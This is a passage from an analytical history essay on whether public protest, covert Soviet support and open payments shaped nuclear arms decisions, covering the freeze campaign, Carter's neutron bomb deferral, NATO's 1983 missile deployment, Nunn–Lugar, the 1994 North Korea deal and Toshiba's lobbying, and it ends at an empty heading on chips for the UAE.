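Cortright and Wittner credit the campaign with a larger change, in how Reagan talked about nuclear weapons. He had opposed every earlier nuclear arms agreement, and his officials had spoken of prevailing in a nuclear war, but by January 1984 he was calling for a world without nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader with whom he eventually signed a treaty, did not take power until March 1985, so a more accommodating partner in Moscow can't explain the change.

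Reagan proposed strategic arms talks on May 9, 1982, more than a month before the New York rally, so the rally cannot have prompted the proposal, contrary to one popular account. Pipes's *Preliminary START Discussions*, a White House memorandum of July 29, 1981, had already discussed how to open consultations with the Soviets on what became the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START). Reagan announced that name in a speech on November 18, 1981, reproduced in Past Daily's *President Reagan and the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks*. In the same speech he offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if Moscow removed its own, a proposal that his officials later linked to protests there. According to *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*, the White House worried more about those European protests than about American ones until at least the end of 1981.

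The administration therefore had a name for the talks before it felt much pressure from the freeze campaign, but it had no start date and no agreed position. In the spring of 1982, Time's *START Turns to STALL* reported that pressure to begin had been building for months. Eight influential senators from both parties, including the Democratic hawk Henry Jackson, were circulating a letter that called for a freeze at equal and much lower levels. The Congressional Research Service (1982) observed that the president's delay had left room for supporters of the freeze, who had introduced resolutions in both houses on March 10. Around this time, the White House set up an interdepartmental group to counter the campaign's influence on public opinion.

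The decision followed quickly. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on these weeks records that Reagan met his National Security Council three times in about a month, beginning on April 21, to settle the American position. He wrote to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, on May 7 and made his public offer two days later. Negotiators met in Geneva in June.

This sequence fits Knopf's claim that the administration had meant to complete a huge modernization of its nuclear forces before negotiating, and that the freeze movement made it prepare a proposal and meet with the Soviets sooner. It doesn't prove the claim, since the senators' letter shows that hawks were impatient too, although some of them may have been responding to the same public mood. The movement's most likely effect was to bring the talks forward. Harrison's estimate of 20 to 40 percentage points for Reagan's move toward a freeze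 seems reasonable if it refers to that timing, but Reagan never accepted a freeze.

The campaign had much less effect on what the American negotiators proposed. Their first offer, in June 1982, would have limited each side to 110 of the largest land-based missiles. Ford points out that this would have let the United States deploy all 100 of the MX missiles it then planned, while the Soviet Union, which had more than 300 heavy missiles, would have had to give up most of them. Ford presents the offer as evidence against Knopf. But Knopf also concludes that protesters have little influence over the details once serious negotiations begin, so the two accounts are compatible on this point.

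Congress also applied pressure, through its votes on the MX missile. After the administration lost one of these votes in late 1982, Representative Al Gore, Senator William Cohen and others made their support for the missile conditional on a more serious effort to negotiate. Cortright writes that the White House had accepted a more flexible approach by late 1983. Robert McFarlane, who was Reagan's national security adviser at the time, told Wittner that getting the money required "an arms control policy worthy of the name." His recollection is unusually useful because he identifies both what the administration wanted and what it had to give in return. The peace groups disliked the bargain because it preserved the missile, but their lobbying against the MX had given the legislators bargaining power.

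It is harder to tell why Reagan's own views seemed to change. In October 1983 he startled Secretary of State George Shultz by suggesting that he might visit the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Reagan had mentioned that arms control remained an issue, and Shultz agreed that they were under political pressure. Wittner quotes both men and takes the exchange as a sign of the movement's influence. Ford argues that Reagan could negotiate from strength once the new missiles were in Europe. The missiles began arriving in November, two months before Reagan's conciliatory speech of January 1984, so the dates fit both explanations. Reagan was also up for re-election that year. Knopf suggests that the movement brought out anti-nuclear leanings Reagan already had.

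### Two objections from the critics

The nuclear freeze movement has critics among supporters of disarmament as well as hawks. Wallis directs a disarmament group and has no incentive to make protest look useless. Yet in *How Boycott and Divestment Campaigns Helped Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, Wallis says that American nuclear policy did not change at all between 1981 and 1984, and that the movement "nearly went extinct" after Reagan's reelection.

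The first claim is overstated, since talks had opened in 1982, but it is nearly right about weapons. The main dispute is over the MX missile. Wittner says that the administration got only 50 of the 200 missiles originally proposed, but the figure of 200 comes from President Carter's plan. According to Ford, Reagan's 1982 plan was for 100, so Congress cut his program by half, not three-quarters. The legislative record supports giving the lobbying campaign some credit for that cut, though the missile was also expensive and nobody had found a convincing place to put it.

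Whether the second claim is true depends on which part of the movement Wallis means. The Freeze Campaign, the organization at its center, faltered after its preferred candidate, Walter Mondale, lost the 1984 election by a landslide, but other groups kept growing. According to Cortright, membership of SANE and the Council for a Livable World peaked in 1986. That year the House voted to limit nuclear testing and cut Reagan's request for missile defense funding, though not all of those measures became law.

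The collapse of the campaign in November 1984 also doesn't show whether it influenced a decision in May 1982. The collapse may even have followed from partial success. Meyer's account of fading attention predicts that people will stop protesting once a president starts to talk about peace, as Reagan had. But they could also stop if he changed only his language, so the decline is poor evidence for either side.

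By the time the 1987 treaty eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the mass demonstrations were over and Gorbachev was making large concessions. Ford argues that the treaty was possible only because Reagan had ignored demands to cancel the American missiles and so gave Moscow a reason to trade. Wallis instead credits boycotts of weapons contractors and local laws against doing business with them, but admits that there is no direct evidence of their impact on the nuclear industry. Ford better explains why the Soviet Union would agree, but not why Reagan had offered to remove the whole class of missiles in 1981, before any American ones were in place.

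### Knopf's statistical study

Three cases can't show whether protest usually helps. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) looked for a general pattern in American willingness to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War. Knopf used multivariate analysis, which estimates how closely each possible cause is related to an outcome while holding the others constant, supplemented by case studies, and found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of decisions to seek talks. In a book published the same year and quoted by Ford, Knopf wrote that the amount of protest was "strongly related" to those decisions.

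Neither phrase gives the size of the effect. A statistically significant relationship is unlikely to arise by chance alone, but it could represent 10 percentage points or 50. There were also only a few decisions to study, so one or two unusual cases, such as Johnson's move toward talks without much protest, can change the result substantially.

International tension makes the result harder to interpret because a dangerous period could have influenced both protesters and presidents, much as the Fukushima meltdown influenced both protesters and the government in Germany. Ford criticizes Knopf for paying too little attention to the security environment. A statistical control for tension solves this problem only if it measures the danger that influenced both groups. Knopf marched for the freeze as a student and worked against the MX as an intern, but he is more cautious than Wittner, who attributes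 most nuclear arms control to the worldwide citizens' movement. Knopf's evidence supports the narrower claim that protest made presidents more willing to start talks.

### Why development was harder to stop

Presidents could give way on talks, atmospheric testing and siting without giving up much. A government that agrees to negotiate still writes its own proposals and can refuse the other side's. A ban on atmospheric tests was tolerable once the laboratories could test underground, and the Army could put its interceptors in North Dakota. Similarly, ranchers, Native American communities and the Mormon Church helped defeat the original plan to move MX missiles around a vast area of Utah and Nevada, but the missile still went into service in 1986.

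Protesters found it much harder to stop the government from developing a weapon. The work went on for years in laboratories and factories, produced no fallout, often met no local opposition, and employed people who had their own representatives in Congress. Stopping it could also leave the country behind if the Soviet Union continued. The freeze was meant to remove that danger by stopping both sides, but it therefore required Soviet agreement, which American voters could not secure.

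In 1992, after a years-long campaign and the collapse of the Soviet Union, Congress cut off funding for nuclear tests, including underground ones. During the Cold War, the campaign against the MX missile came closest to stopping a major weapon, but Congress still allowed 50 missiles, which together could carry 500 warheads.

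## Soviet support for campaigns against NATO weapons

Between 1977 and 1983 the Soviet Union secretly supported campaigns in Western Europe against two kinds of American nuclear weapon. The first was the neutron bomb, a warhead designed to kill mainly by radiation. In April 1978 President Carter postponed its production. The second was a new generation of medium-range missiles, which NATO began to deploy in November 1983 despite enormous protests. Few other secret attempts to use money to restrain a rival are as well documented, because some Soviet and East German records have since become public.

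Soviet officials called this kind of work active measures, a term that covered propaganda, forgeries and front organizations. A front organization presents itself as independent but takes its money or direction from a government or party.

### From Moscow to the peace groups

The most important front was the World Peace Council, based in Helsinki. In a June 1982 report, now in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982), State Department analysts described the probable route of its money. Soviet workers gave a day's wages to the Soviet Peace Fund, usually because the authorities required it. The fund passed money to the Council through the official Soviet peace committee or through the International Department, the Communist Party office that dealt with foreign communist parties. The Council then supported its 135 national affiliates. Some of the money probably went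 through local communist parties instead.

Soviet money paid for newspapers, advertisements, mimeograph machines and travel to World Peace Council events. Vadim Zagladin, deputy head of the Soviet Communist Party's International Department, admitted some of this in May 1982. He told a Vienna newspaper that a Soviet fund helped European "peace committees" print newspapers and paid for Soviet participants in demonstrations in Vienna, Amsterdam and Brussels. State Department analysts gave no total and did not know exactly how the money reached a second network of committees, which campaigned on European security. At least 16 of those committees shared members with the World Peace Council's affiliates.

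The last step was to form a coalition, in which a communist party or front group would join churches, students, environmentalists and social democrats who had their own reasons for opposing a weapon. Communists could offer experienced organizers and reliable volunteers, which new coalitions often lack. According to Time's *Disarming Threat to Stability*, many of the marshals at a huge protest in Bonn on October 10, 1981, belonged to West Germany's tiny Communist Party. Moscow could therefore help organize a demonstration even when most of the crowd had no connection to Moscow.

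### A warhead in the budget

American physicists conceived the neutron bomb, which the military called an enhanced radiation warhead, in 1958. It is a small hydrogen bomb with a weaker blast and stronger radiation than an ordinary nuclear weapon of its size. In the 1970s the US Army wanted it for short-range Lance missiles and artillery shells in Europe, where the Soviet bloc had many more tanks than NATO. The radiation would kill tank crews through their armor, and the smaller blast would do less damage to nearby West German towns. Time reported that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger persuaded President Ford in 1975 to pay for the first devices.

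Herbert Scoville, a former deputy director of the CIA and a critic of the weapon, calculated that it would reduce damage to buildings by only 10 percent, and that stopping tanks spread over a wide area would take hundreds of warheads. In *Weapon questioned*, a 1981 report by the New Zealand news agency NZPA, an American official replied that the damage would be much smaller if the warhead exploded high above the ground. Other critics objected that commanders would be quicker to use a nuclear weapon that seemed less destructive, and that the war could then escalate.

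On June 6, 1977, the *Washington Post* reported that the federal budget contained money for a "neutron killer warhead." According to Viola's *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981* (2015), the article surprised Carter, although Ford had approved the program and the United States had presented it to NATO the year before. Neutron weapons were already publicly known. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* notes that Congress had openly debated them in the early 1960s, and that *US News & World Report* had described one in 1959 as a "death ray" that would kill people and leave buildings undamaged.

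That contrast between people and buildings became the most effective argument against the bomb. At a public meeting in Mississippi on July 21, a young man asked Carter why he would encourage a weapon that seemed to put property ahead of human life. The question closely matched a theme the CIA found in Soviet propaganda, Ferran notes in *Inside a ‘$100 Million’ Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago*. But the young man could have got the idea from other Americans, since Ferran also reports that an American journalist had asked President Kennedy much the same question in 1961.

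### Moscow's summer campaign

The Soviet campaign against the neutron bomb started about a month after the *Post* article. CIA analysts described it in a study dated September 2, 1977, which the agency released in the file *Meeting with HPSCI Staffer Loch Johnson, 16 February 1978* (1978). American monitors recorded more than 3,000 items of Soviet commentary a week. Hardly any were about the neutron bomb in the week of July 4, but it was the main subject from July 25 to August 14. On July 30 the Soviet news agency, TASS, issued its first formal statement on American foreign policy since 1974. The World Peace Council organized a "Week of Action" for August 6–13, and midway through that week *Pravda* published an appeal against the bomb by 28 communist parties.

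Front groups demonstrated outside the American consulate in Istanbul, delivered notes to three consulates in West Germany and sent a protest to the United Nations from Peru. The analysts thought these groups were meant to sustain the protest and draw in non-communists, so that a Soviet effort would look like a general public reaction.

The study is strong evidence that Moscow ran a coordinated campaign. The analysts also called it successful, but they had less evidence for this, because counting what Soviet outlets published could not show how many Western Europeans changed their minds. They acknowledged that non-communist newspapers might criticize the weapon for several reasons, including "an honest dislike of the neutron bomb." One of the articles they considered most valuable to Moscow appeared in the *International Herald Tribune* under the name of its author, a Soviet Nobel laureate,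 so readers could see that a Soviet scientist had written it.

The CIA also had a reason to emphasize Soviet skill with the press. In February 1978 it sent the study to a House subcommittee interested in the agency's own dealings with journalists. An official had recommended sending it because "it helps our cause to demonstrate the media capability of the Soviets." The claim of success should therefore be treated with caution, though this motive casts little doubt on the dates and counts.

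In January 1978, according to a later State Department analysis that Ferran quotes, Brezhnev and other Soviet officials wrote to Western politicians warning that the bomb would threaten détente, the easing of tension between the blocs. Soviet organizers then held a series of conferences under different names to build pressure before a UN meeting on disarmament that spring.

### Opposition in the Netherlands and West Germany

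Dutch communists started a campaign called Stop the Neutron Bomb in 1977. It spread far beyond communists and collected more than a million signatures, many times the number of people who voted for their party. Many Dutch Christians opposed nuclear weapons for religious reasons. The Dutch defense minister, Roelof Kruisinga, resigned in March 1978 because the cabinet would not reject the neutron bomb outright, and parliament then came out against it.

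In West Germany the most damaging criticism came from within Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's own Social Democratic Party. In July 1977 Egon Bahr, a senior member of the party, called the neutron bomb a perversion of thinking. Schmidt could hardly dismiss him as a communist agitator. The historian Jonathan Haslam told Ferran that years of détente had left the West German public unprepared for a new arms race on its own soil.

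The American and West German governments each tried to get others to take the political blame for the weapon. Schmidt did not refuse it, but he didn't want West Germany to be the only country on the European mainland to accept it, and he wanted Washington to take responsibility for deciding to build it. Carter wanted the allies to promise to deploy it before he ordered production.

### Why Carter deferred production

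By early 1978 American officials had worked out a compromise. The United States would announce production and offer to give up the weapon in exchange for Soviet restraint, and the allies would accept deployment about two years later if Moscow refused. Carter stopped the plan in March, shortly before NATO was due to endorse it. On April 7 he announced he was deferring production, but he kept the option of resuming it. The Press' *Moscow* (1978) reports that TASS dismissed the deferral as mere tactics.

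In Viola's account, Carter came to believe that the neutron bomb would do little to deter an attack and that using it could lead to all-out nuclear war, so its military value did not justify the political damage. Viola rejects the two usual explanations, that Carter had moral qualms and that the Europeans didn't want the weapon on their soil. Declassified records show that Carter's administration quietly began making components in 1978 but did not assemble them. In March 1980 Carter told a visiting West German politician, Franz Josef Strauss, "we are still building the neutron bomb."

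Carter's decision to make the weapon's components is good evidence against a purely moral explanation, but it also weakens Viola's own, because if Carter saw little use for the weapon, he had little reason to make its parts. Viola quotes a note of August 2, 1978, in which Carter told his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that he would produce and deploy the weapon "if Europeans will commit to accept them." Carter wrote this four months after the deferral, so he may have been justifying himself or setting a condition he expected nobody to meet. If the note was sincere, the lack of an allied commitment was a large part of the reason for the deferral.

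Robert Gates, who worked on Carter's National Security Council staff and later directed the CIA, also stressed the allies' reluctance. Ferran quotes him recalling that Carter thought no ally wanted the weapon on its soil and considered it a political liability. William Casey, Reagan's CIA director, said in 1984 that Carter had reversed himself after persuading the allies to commit to the bomb "at great political risk." Casey had managed Reagan's 1980 campaign against Carter and had little reason to be generous. The two accounts can be reconciled, since allied leaders had accepted the compromise in private but none would ask for the weapon in public. *Elusive Equality* (Vigil, 2014), a history of the arms race in Europe, also blames Carter for "bungling" the affair.

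Protest probably mattered mainly because it made it dangerous for allied leaders to say in public what some of them accepted in private. It may also have affected Carter directly. Brzezinski recalled him worrying that people would remember his administration for introducing bombs that killed people and left buildings standing. But Carter had defended the bomb in Mississippi as no more immoral than other nuclear weapons, so he seems to have worried more about his reputation than about its ethics.

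The most likely explanation combines these causes. Allied governments would not commit publicly, largely because the weapon was so unpopular, and Carter already had enough doubts to treat their reluctance as a reason to stop. A president keener on the weapon might have gone ahead. In April 1978 Reagan, not yet president, said that it "could be the ideal deterrent" (Biddle, 1981, *Neutron Bomb*).

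The effect of Soviet support was limited to the opposition that would not have existed without it. Moscow did not cause the *Post* article, and Bahr and the Dutch churches had their own reasons to object. Soviet propaganda probably intensified and prolonged the dispute, and the communists' petition put pressure on Dutch politicians. Gates considered the campaign one of the most aggressive covert operations the Soviet Union ever carried out in Europe, but he wrote only that it had shaped Carter's view "to some extent." His judgment is plausible, and he had no obvious motive to play down Soviet influence. Soviet support may have made the deferral somewhat more likely, but the evidence does not show that it was decisive.

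A Hungarian Communist official called the campaign one of the most significant and successful since the Second World War, and Casey gave it similar credit. Neither man's praise adds much evidence that it worked, because officials who run a campaign like to report success to their superiors, and Casey was criticizing a president from the other party.

The campaign may have contributed to the deferral, but it did not stop the United States from making the components. They were already at a plant in Texas when Reagan approved the finished weapon in August 1981, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Time's *Despite some European fears, the U.S. decides to build the neutron bomb* reports that a TASS commentary responded by accusing Reagan of "cannibalistic instincts." The assembled warheads stayed in the United States, and no European ally ever accepted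 them.

### Where the $100 million came from

The released text of the CIA's 1977 study does not contain the $100 million figure that writers often cite as the agency's estimate of the Soviet campaign's cost. Reagan told reporters in August 1981 that the Soviet Union had spent about $100 million "in Western Europe alone a few years ago." At a Halloween party in 1984, Casey said "we figure" that the Soviets had spent about that much. In the remarks Ferran quotes, neither man explained how anyone had calculated the figure. It can be traced publicly at least as far back as Reagan's comment, but not to a calculation that outsiders can check.

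Soon after Reagan spoke, the State Department explained what the estimate included. According to NZPA, it covered subsidies to Western European communist parties and front groups, advertisements, trips by Soviet lobbyists to the West, and trips by Western groups to Moscow. NZPA gave the total as more than $120 million, but it may have converted Reagan's figure into New Zealand dollars, which were worth less than American dollars at the time.

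The estimate is much less impressive because it includes ordinary subsidies to Western communist parties, which Moscow had supported long before the neutron bomb and would have kept supporting without it. Judging whether covert money bought Carter's decision requires knowing the additional spending on the campaign, but the State Department's explanation, as NZPA reported it, did not separate that from the ordinary subsidies.

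NZPA also dates the spending to the previous three years, which would mean August 1978 to August 1981. Carter had already deferred production in April 1978, so money spent in those years could not have influenced his decision. NZPA may have summarized the department loosely, since Reagan had spoken of "a few years ago." A former Soviet diplomat told Ferran that he doubted the total and thought any influence campaign had been broader than the neutron bomb. The CIA's count for the summer of 1977 contradicts his view of the campaign's breadth, at least for those weeks, but it doesn't support the total.

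The $100 million figure is best read as a rough official estimate of Soviet political spending in Western Europe, some of which went to the campaign against the neutron bomb. The true amount could be higher or lower.

### The missiles NATO decided on in 1979

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three accurate warheads that could reach targets across Western Europe. NATO responded on December 12, 1979, with its dual-track decision. According to the Wilson Center's *Whither Pax Atomica?*, NATO offered to negotiate limits on the SS-20, and if the talks failed it would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles from 1983.

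Soviet leaders began working against the decision before NATO made it. The Communist Party's secretariat approved propaganda measures in October 1979. In April 1980 it approved further steps to stir up public opposition in Western Europe, and the Politburo, the party's top leadership, ratified them.

The best-known petition against the missiles was the Krefeld Appeal, adopted at a meeting in Krefeld, West Germany, in November 1980. It asked the government in Bonn to withdraw its consent to the new American missiles but made no similar demand about the Soviet SS-20s already in place. Its first signers included Petra Kelly, a founder of the Green party, and Gert Bastian, a retired general, neither of whom was a communist. The main organizer, Josef Weber, belonged to the German Peace Union, a small party that West German communists and East German envoys had founded in 1960 and that East Germany's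 ruling party financed and controlled.

Weber and his colleagues eventually claimed more than four million signatures. This total is unreliable because they kept the lists in his office, let nobody inspect them, and seem to have counted the signature of an organization's leader as the signatures of all its members. The protests did draw large crowds, however. Several hundred thousand people attended the one in Bonn in October 1981, and about five million took part in demonstrations around the world in October 1983, by Wittner's count.

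The campaigns did not stop NATO from deploying the missiles. In 1983, voters kept supporters of the missiles in power in two of the most important countries, electing Helmut Kohl's coalition in West Germany in March and reelecting Margaret Thatcher in Britain in June. The West German parliament approved the deployment on November 22, and the first missiles arrived there the next day. The Soviet delegation then walked out of the negotiations in Geneva.

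The opponents of the neutron bomb had an easier task. In 1978 no ally had publicly promised to accept the weapon, and Carter could drop it by declining to act. By 1983 the governments had been committed to the missiles for almost four years, and giving them up would have looked like surrender to Moscow. NATO had also offered to negotiate, so ministers could blame the Soviet Union when the talks failed.

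Protest seems to have had more effect on missile deployment in the Netherlands than in West Germany. The Dutch government put off a decision on its share of NATO's cruise missiles until November 1985, and none had arrived when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate such weapons. The leading Dutch peace group had by then kept its distance from the communists for years.

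### How much did Moscow direct?

The German historian Gerhard Wettig treats the campaign against the missiles as a Soviet offensive. In his account, Moscow chose the aims, East Germany's ruling party supplied money and instructions, and West German communists used these to organize appeals and demonstrations that drew in people who did not know who was behind them. He relies heavily on party records, including the decisions of 1979 and 1980 and reports of meetings at which Soviet officials told foreign communists what to do.

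Two other historians, Holger Nehring and Benjamin Ziemann, reject the idea that Moscow steered the West German peace movement. They argue that Wettig misunderstands the movement, which in their view grew out of changes in West German society and included people with many different reasons for joining. Communist officials could write plans for such a movement and claim credit for it, but their files reflect the view of people who wanted to control it.

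Wettig's account of the Krefeld Appeal is well supported. A party under East German control organized the appeal, and its text suited Soviet policy by leaving out the SS-20s. The omission is weaker evidence of Soviet influence than the money is, since West Germans could vote only for their own parliament and had good reason to concentrate on what it was about to decide. The records also show that Yuri Andropov, who succeeded Brezhnev, and his defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, doubted that public pressure would prevent the deployment, though Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko was more hopeful in April 1983.

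The evidence that peace groups were independent of Moscow is stronger outside West Germany. The Dutch Inter-Church Peace Council was an early supporter of unilateral disarmament, and Dutch communists tried to infiltrate its local chapters. In 1978 Moscow sent delegates to lead a youth march in Amsterdam against the neutron bomb. According to Time, the Council rebelled and afterwards kept its distance from the communists, although the two still cooperated in some places. In 1981 the Dutch intelligence service declared the Council free of communist infiltration. The interior minister told parliament there was "not even a scrap of evidence" that it had taken money from the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service.

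In Britain, activists launched an appeal for European Nuclear Disarmament in April 1980. Their pamphlet *No Cruise Missiles, No SS20s* opposed Soviet missiles as well as American ones. They also sought allies among dissidents whom the Soviet authorities wanted to silence. In the summer of 1982, Western activists who were in Moscow for an officially approved peace march met members of the Group for Establishing Trust, a small independent organization that had called the Soviet peace committee a tool of foreign policy. Moscow probably did not control a movement that sought such allies.

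American analysts concluded in a report now in the Reagan Library that the East German government's praise of Western peace movements had backfired. Young East Germans and Lutheran clergy had begun to criticize the arms policies of both blocs in late 1981. In his New Year's address for 1982, the country's leader, Erich Honecker, welcomed the growth of peace movements in East Germany and Western Europe, which gave these critics an opening to go further. In February about 1,500 young people marched in Dresden, in what the analysts called the first unauthorized peace demonstration in East Germany's history. The government then threatened to expel students from school for wearing a patch with the words "Swords into Plowshares."

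These cases concern other groups, so they don't refute Wettig's account of the Krefeld Appeal, but they show that communist involvement in one part of a movement is poor evidence about the rest. The most defensible conclusion is that Moscow and East Berlin directed some organizations, influenced the wording of some demands and helped with the logistics of some demonstrations. They had much less influence over turnout and could not make churches or independent groups follow instructions.

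Time's 1981 report said there was no concrete evidence that Moscow was funding pacifist groups on a large scale, although Denmark had expelled a Soviet diplomat who had reportedly given money to peace organizations. That was a fair summary of what journalists could prove at the time, but later records on the German Peace Union show that the lack of proof did not mean there was no money.

Soviet support may even have hurt the campaign against the missiles. The Wilson Center observes that Moscow's open encouragement made it easier for Western governments to dismiss independent protesters as mouthpieces for Soviet propaganda. The earlier formula includes this harm as the cost of discovery, but nobody has measured how large it was in this case.

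### The accusation against the American freeze

Critics of the American campaign for a nuclear freeze made similar accusations. In the best-known, *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, the *Reader's Digest* editor Barron (1982) called the freeze one of the largest active-measures campaigns since the Second World War. He said the KGB had induced millions of people to make common cause with the Soviet Union, but added that most of them were patriotic and sincere. *Moscow and the Peace Offensive* (1982), a Washington policy paper, attributed the shift in European opinion "in great part" to Soviet propaganda.

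Barron had good information about how Soviet influence worked. He described the World Peace Council's dependence on Moscow, and much of his account of the neutron bomb campaign matches the CIA's. His main witness was Stanislav Levchenko, who had run active measures from the KGB's office in Tokyo. Levchenko could explain the KGB's methods, but he fled to the United States in late 1979, before Randall Forsberg proposed the freeze in 1980. He therefore could not have seen from the inside whether the KGB was using those methods on the American freeze campaign.

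The House Intelligence Committee questioned Levchenko too. In a transcript in the Reagan Library, one speaker calls him one of the most knowledgeable people in the West on the subject. The committee also heard from the CIA and the FBI. In December 1982 its chairman, Edward Boland, said the hearings had produced no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated the freeze movement. In a report that the committee released in March 1983, the FBI concluded that Soviet officials and American communists had tried to influence the movement but did not control it.

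The White House kept a file on Soviet active measures and the nuclear freeze campaign. The two State Department reports released from it concern East German protesters and the funding of the World Peace Council, and neither contains evidence about the American campaign. The archive withheld another 32 pages on active measures on national security grounds, so the released pages don't show whether officials had stronger evidence. The investigators did have access to secret intelligence, so their conclusions are better evidence than the file's title.

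Reagan made his remark about "foreign agents" in the fall of 1982, as millions of Americans were voting on the freeze. When reporters asked for evidence, the White House pointed to published articles, including Barron's. Reagan's authority made a magazine exposé more persuasive, though he had added no public evidence. The accusation also forced campaigners to defend their loyalty when they wanted to discuss weapons. The House of Representatives still passed its weakened freeze resolution in May 1983, about six weeks after the FBI's findings became public.

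## Open payments, investment and lobbying across borders

The Soviet Union hid its support for European campaigns, so it could not demand a particular decision in return or complain in public if the money achieved nothing. A government that pays openly can tie its money to an act that inspectors can check, such as the removal of a warhead, and withhold the next installment if the act isn't carried out. The recipient government can defend the deal to voters by showing them what the country received.

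States and companies also spend money to loosen controls, usually because they want to buy or sell a technology. The purpose of this spending is often much harder to identify.

### Warheads for reactor fuel

In late 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, Congress let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million on what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, often called Nunn–Lugar. The United States mostly paid contractors for equipment and services and gave recipient governments little cash. That made the money harder to steal and easier to defend in Congress, but it slowed delivery.

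Ukraine had inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads, although Moscow kept the launch codes. In November 1993 the Ukrainian parliament ratified the START arms treaty with conditions. It wanted compensation and security guarantees, and its terms would have left more than half of the warheads in place. On January 14, 1994, the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents signed an agreement. Ukraine would send every warhead to Russia for dismantling, and Russia would compensate Ukraine for the uranium with fuel for its power stations. Washington promised Ukraine at least $175 million in Nunn–Lugar aid and advanced Russia $60 million to start the fuel shipments. The exchange went in stages. Ukraine sent at least 200 warheads in the first ten months and received 100 tons of fuel in return.

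Ukraine's parliament dropped its conditions on the treaty within three weeks. Washington doubled its Nunn–Lugar pledge in March, and the last warheads left in June 1996. This is better evidence of influence than most cases offer, because parliament had stated its terms in public and changed its position after getting much of what it asked for. But if Ukraine had kept the warheads, it would have had to spend heavily to gain control of them and maintain them, and it would have faced isolation. The payment probably had more effect on when Ukraine agreed than on whether it eventually would.

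The deal also included promises to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia broke its promise by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022. Another government considering selling its warheads will remember this, and a larger payment may not reassure it.

Kazakhstan had about 1,400 strategic warheads and sent the last of them to Russia in April 1995. It also sold the United States roughly 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, which an American team flew from a poorly protected plant to Tennessee in November 1994. Kazakhstan received cash and aid reportedly worth about $25 million for the uranium.

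The largest purchase was from Russia itself. Under a February 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and an American company bought the diluted uranium as reactor fuel. American monitors visited the Russian plants to check that the uranium came from weapons. The two governments expected the deal to be worth about $12 billion over 20 years, and Russian officials later put the country's earnings at about $17 billion. For years before the last delivery in December 2013, the fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity. Electricity customers covered most of the cost, so the program did not depend on annual grants from Congress.

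The uranium purchase did little to make Russia disarm, since Russia was already retiring these warheads and kept several hundred tons more of the same material. But it did determine what happened to the uranium from them, at a time when Russia was poor and its storage sites were badly guarded.

### The reactor freeze in North Korea

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, which could supply plutonium for bombs. It also agreed to stop building two larger reactors and eventually dismantle all these facilities. In return, an international consortium would build two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was running, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. The consortium estimated that the new reactors would cost $4.6 billion, most of which South Korea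 and Japan agreed to pay.

International inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and confirmed the freeze for eight years. The two larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, never operated. The United States spent about $400 million on the arrangement, mostly on oil, and the money was well spent even though the arrangement later collapsed.

Both sides had complaints long before the end. Oil often arrived late because many members of Congress disliked paying for it, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002. North Korea had been secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb that inspectors at Yongbyon could not see. American diplomats confronted North Korean officials in October 2002 and said afterwards that the officials had admitted it, but North Korea denied making any such admission.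 The consortium suspended the oil, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Specialists still dispute how far the enrichment work had progressed by 2002, but in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant.

Ukraine had given up something it could not easily get back, but North Korea kept its reactor, spent fuel and engineers. It could restart plutonium production quickly, and it had reason to preserve that threat while it waited for the rest of its payment. The reactors it had been promised, the most valuable part of the bargain, were years away, so each side could suspect the other of stalling. An open payment also secures only what the payer can verify. Washington got its plutonium freeze, but it had no inspectors at the places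 where North Korea might be working on uranium.

### Toshiba's campaign in Washington

Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-guided milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the controls. The sales broke the rules of CoCom, the committee through which Western governments and Japan restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. American officials said the machines helped make Soviet submarines quieter and harder to find. After the sales became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and on June 30 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban both companies' products for at least two years.

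Toshiba hired Washington lawyers and former officials, printed apologies in American newspapers and encouraged its American employees and customers to contact Congress. Computer makers that relied on Toshiba's parts had their own reasons to object to sanctions. The trade act that President Reagan signed in August 1988 banned imports from the subsidiary for three years but barred the parent company only from selling to the US government, with exceptions.

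Lobbying probably helped to shrink the penalty between the Senate vote and the final act, but the Reagan administration also opposed a broad ban, and some American buyers would have complained without encouragement. Japan still tightened its export control law in 1987 under American pressure. Toshiba protected its American market but did not persuade Washington or Tokyo that such sales should be legal.

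### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

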